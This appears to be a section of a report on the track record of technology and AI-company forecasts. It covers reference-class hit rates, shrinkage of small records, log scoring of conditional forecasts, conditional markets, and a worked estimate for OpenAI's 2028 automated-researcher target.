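*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The State of AI Report (2026) is the closest in subject to company timelines. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later.

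| Review | What it graded | What counted as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 35%, or 37% for technology |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, short and long | The same | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
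| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | "Good and timely" | Under 50%, but about 80% in computers and communication |
| State of AI Report | 69 one-year AI predictions | Its authors judged it right | 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits |

Different grading rules account for much of the gap between 35% and 76%. Mullins counted an event that came too early as a miss, while Kott and Perconti accepted a qualified prototype anywhere in the world, however early it appeared. The choice of documents also matters. Under the same grading rule, Mullins found a hit rate of about a third for forecasts 11 to 20 years ahead, whereas the earlier study found 14% for all forecasts more than ten years ahead.

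Forecasting method seems to affect accuracy, but the evidence is limited. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16% of the time, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single report published in 1964. Fye and colleagues make a more useful distinction, finding that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

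Neither of the two most detailed reviews shows how accurate conditional forecasts are. Kott and Perconti deleted the conditions, so that "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became a plain prediction. Mullins excluded forecasts containing "may" or "could", and forecasts that one event would cause another. Under Mullins's rules, Altman and Pachocki's statement that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 wouldn't count as a forecast.

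### How far the reviews apply to AI companies

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins review for a grant-making organisation, still concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that such exercises teach little. Old forecasts are often vague and rarely include a probability. Forecasters seldom had much reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser also found the comparison with random guesses unconvincing, since a forecaster can score well by making easy predictions. The reviews also aren't independent of each other. Mullins worked on both studies that use the 30% rule, and Kahn and Wiener's book is in both Mullins's and Albright's samples.

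The biggest difference between AI company forecasts and those in Mullins's sample is who made them. Most of the sample came from governments, international bodies and research groups with no product to sell, and those forecasts were too late about as often as too early. Companies' dates for their own products are nearly always too early. The published hit rates therefore probably overstate how accurate company forecasts are.

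Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, scientists gave forecasts about sensing, command and cyber systems an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggested that forecasts about computers succeeded because capability and cost were already following steady trends in 1967.

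Only some AI milestones have a measured trend to extrapolate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 1995 textbook that plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Forecasts of general machine intelligence, which had no agreed measure, mostly did badly. An automated AI researcher falls between these cases, because the length of tasks AI can complete follows a measured trend but reflects only part of what a researcher does.

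The best evidence would be a long list of AI company forecasts with known results, but Sarma and colleagues note that the field doesn't have one yet. The State of AI Report's 48% comes from outsiders who grade themselves and forecast only a year ahead. They found that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer than that.

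### Shrinking a small record

A company that has met its only deadline hasn't shown that it meets every deadline. One way to avoid reading too much into a short record is to add some imaginary forecasts to it, with an ordinary rate of success. If the imaginary record is one hit in four, the formula is:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 1) / (forecasts + 4)

The correction adds an imaginary record of one hit in four statements to the company's real record. Statisticians call the imaginary record a *prior* and the pull toward it *shrinkage*. Suppose a company has made ten dated statements about breakthroughs and met none. Its raw rate is zero, which can't be right for the next statement, and its corrected rate is 1/14, or about 7%. If the ten statements restated only three separate milestones, the company has failed three times, and the corrected rate is 1/7, or about 14%. A company with one hit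 in one statement has a corrected rate of 2/5, or 40%, rather than 100%.

The rate and weight of the one-in-four prior are both judgements. The rate is lower than most of those in the table of reviews because companies have more reason to announce early dates than most of those forecasters did. A prior of two hits in eight has the same average but changes more slowly, so no hits in three gives 18% instead of 14%, and one hit in one gives 33% instead of 40%. The choice of weight hardly matters with a long record, as twenty hits in forty gives 48% with the lighter prior and 46% with the heavier one.

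The corrected rate is the middle of a wide range. For a company with no hits in three forecasts, the formula gives 14%, but there is still a 5% chance that the company's true rate is above 39%.

Each kind of milestone needs its own record. Suppose a company has released 20 ordinary products on time and missed all three of its dates for breakthroughs. The formula turns its combined record of 20 out of 23 into 78%, which someone might apply to the next breakthrough. Separate records give 88% for products and 14% for breakthroughs. Accuracy also varies by category in real forecasts. In a July 2026 analysis that gave half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report scored 75% on predictions of what companies would do and 38% on predictions about investment.

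Splitting leaves fewer cases in each group, so a reasonable compromise is to separate only the kinds of milestone that fail for different reasons, such as factories and breakthroughs, and to keep the rest together.

### Scoring a forecast with a condition

A hit rate treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. The *log score* takes confidence into account. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes 60% can expect an average score of −0.67 if they report 60%, but −0.78 if they report 80%.

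Now suppose a company forecasts that it will release a product on time if it makes a breakthrough. If there is no breakthrough, the forecast is usually void and costs the company nothing, even if the company had told everyone that the breakthrough was nearly certain. The repair is to score the condition as well. Call the breakthrough A and the timely release B. The joint score then splits into two parts:

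ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

The first part scores the forecast of the breakthrough, and the second scores the forecast of what would follow. If the breakthrough doesn't happen, the second part is omitted and the whole score is ln(1 − P(A)). A company that gave the breakthrough a probability of 0.8 would then score ln 0.2, or about −1.61.

The table compares that company, which also gave a timely release 0.9 after a breakthrough, with a sceptic who gave 0.3 and 0.5.

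| What happens | Company | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 0.7 = −0.36 |
| Breakthrough, release on time | ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = −0.33 | ln 0.3 + ln 0.5 = −1.90 |
| Breakthrough, release late | ln 0.8 + ln 0.1 = −2.53 | ln 0.3 + ln 0.5 = −1.90 |

If void forecasts were left out, the first row would be a tie. The split also helps a reader see where a company goes wrong. A company may be bad at predicting breakthroughs but good at estimating how long the engineering will take afterward. In that case, its estimate of "within a year of the breakthrough" deserves some trust, but its date for the breakthrough doesn't.

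Correcting and scoring forecasts this way requires the forecaster to give probabilities. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes a funder whose staff routinely do this, such as by recording 70% confidence that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. AI companies mostly publish dates without probabilities, so readers who want to score these forecasts have to supply the probabilities themselves.

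### Conditional questions and markets

Forecasting platforms can ask for conditional probabilities directly. Metaculus has paired questions of the form "If A happens, will B happen?" and "If A doesn't happen, will B happen?". Once the answer to A is known, the platform cancels one question and scores the other. Similarly, traders in a conditional market bet money on B and get their stakes back if A doesn't happen.

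The refunds make such markets unattractive when the condition is unlikely. Say a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if B happens, and a trader thinks the right price is 60 cents. If A has a 10% chance, the trader expects to make only a tenth of 10 cents, or one cent. That is a 2% return on money that could be tied up until March 2028, so few people will bother to correct the price.

You can also get a conditional probability by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of "A". With prices of 6 and 12 cents, the answer is 50%. But if thin trading has left each price off by up to a cent, the true probability could be from 5/13 to 7/11, or 38% to 64%.

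A liquid market can still mislead people about causes. Suppose traders bet on whether OpenAI will announce its automated researcher by March 2028, in one market that applies if it pauses training for safety reasons in 2027 and another that applies if it doesn't. Very strong models would make both a pause and the announcement more likely. The numbers below are invented.

| | Very strong models | Weaker models | Overall |
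|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 40% | 60% | |
| Chance of a pause | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Chance of the announcement after a pause | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of the announcement without a pause | 60% | 10% | 24% |

In both cases a pause makes the announcement less likely. But the market would correctly show 40% with a pause and 24% without one, because a pause is a sign of strong models. Someone who read the prices as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing speeds up research.

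Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Those are questions about causes, and a conditional forecast answers them only if nothing else influences both the choice and the result. Choosing at random whether to pause would solve this problem, but no company is likely to agree to that. The forecast is still useful to someone who only wants to know what to expect once a pause has happened.

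### The March 2028 target from start to finish

The procedure below uses what outsiders knew on 5 December 2026.

Under the coding checklist, Pachocki's October 2025 statement is a target with a deadline of 31 March 2028 and no stated condition or probability. He didn't define "larger research projects", so the result is recorded as "cannot be scored". The June and September 2026 versions get their own rows.

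The forecaster can instead use the criterion proposed earlier, which requires a system to complete at least eight of ten 500-hour research projects with no help on the substance.

**Choose a reference class.** Several are defensible. The third column applies the one-in-four prior to each record.

| Reference class | Record | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-type dates from AI company leaders | 0 of 2 | 17% |
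| OpenAI's research intern, graded strictly | 0 of 1 | 20% |
| Narrow AI capabilities, graded strictly | 1 of 3 | 29% |
| Long-range technology forecasts, from Mullins | 47 of 128 | 36% |
| OpenAI's research intern, graded loosely | 1 of 1 | 40% |
| Narrow AI capabilities, graded loosely | 2 of 3 | 43% |
| One-year AI predictions, from the State of AI Report | 33 of 69 | 47% |

The estimate ranges from 17% to 47%, and grading a single past milestone loosely rather than strictly can change it by as much as 20 points. Because the criterion for 2028 is strict, past milestones should be graded strictly too, which removes two of the higher figures. Mullins's rule would also count an arrival as late as December 2028 as a hit. The automated researcher is harder to achieve than a narrow capability but easier than most versions of AGI, so an estimate between 17% and 29% is a sensible start.

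The class also affects the likely date if OpenAI misses its deadline. The company allowed itself 29 months. If the project took 1.7 times as long as planned, like Musk's late factories and products, it would finish in December 2029. A factor of 2.3, as for Amodei's prediction about code at Anthropic, would move the date to May 2031, and a factor of 4.0, as for Tesla's first rides without a monitor, would move it to mid-2035.

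Adjusting a forecast away from the reference class needs strong evidence, and the task-length trend provides some. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches 500 hours around the end of 2027. But the criterion requires about 80% success, which adds roughly ten months and moves the date to autumn 2028. Meeting the deadline would require a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

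That is plausible, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But METR was measuring well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning in September. The trend justifies raising the estimate from the reference class's base rate to about 30%. Reasonable people who choose other reference classes or give the trend more or less weight could estimate anywhere from 15% to 45%.

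Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that would be reasons to abandon longer timelines: AI systems that complete multiweek software projects by themselves, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. For OpenAI's target, a forecaster can list signs to look for by June 2027 and decide beforehand how much each would change the forecast.

| Sign by June 2027 | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
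|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator sees OpenAI's system finish a multiweek project alone | 4 | 63% |
| People step in on fewer than a quarter of successful four- to eight-hour tasks | 2 | 46% |
| OpenAI pauses its main training runs for three months or more | 0.6 | 20% |
| People still step in on more than half of those tasks | 0.4 | 15% |
| OpenAI moves the date or stops calling the goal a researcher | 0.3 | 11% |

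The ratios are guesses, and someone else might choose 3 where the table has 4. Writing them down early makes it harder for a forecaster to decide, after bad news, that the news never mattered. It would be wrong to multiply all the ratios together, because the signs overlap. For example, a system that finishes a multiweek project alone would presumably need little help with an eight-hour task.

**Write the question to be scored.** OpenAI might have such a system and never let anyone test it. The forecaster should therefore ask two linked questions:

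1. By 31 December 2028, will an outside evaluator publish the results of the ten-project test on a system that OpenAI had by 31 March 2028?
2. If so, did the system complete at least eight of the projects?

Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI has a system that would pass a test. The chance of a published test is 50% if it has such a system and 10% if it doesn't. The chance of a published pass is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the chance of a published fail is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. The remaining 78% is the chance of no published test.

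The answer to the first question is then 22%, and the answer to the second is 0.15 / 0.22, or 68%. Someone who saw only the 68% on a forecasting site might think OpenAI was likely to meet its target. The figure is high because a company is more willing to be tested when it expects to pass.

A forecaster might give a 60% probability to the simpler claim that OpenAI will *announce* an automated AI researcher by 31 March 2028. The deployment formula adds the remaining delay before customers could use the system.

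If no test takes place, the forecaster scores ln 0.78, or −0.25, on the linked pair. A pass would give ln 0.15, or −1.90, and a failed test ln 0.07, or −2.66. A more optimistic forecaster, who gave the test a 0.8 probability of taking place and a 0.9 probability of a pass if it did, would score much better after a pass, at −0.33, but would score −1.61 if OpenAI never gave an evaluator access.
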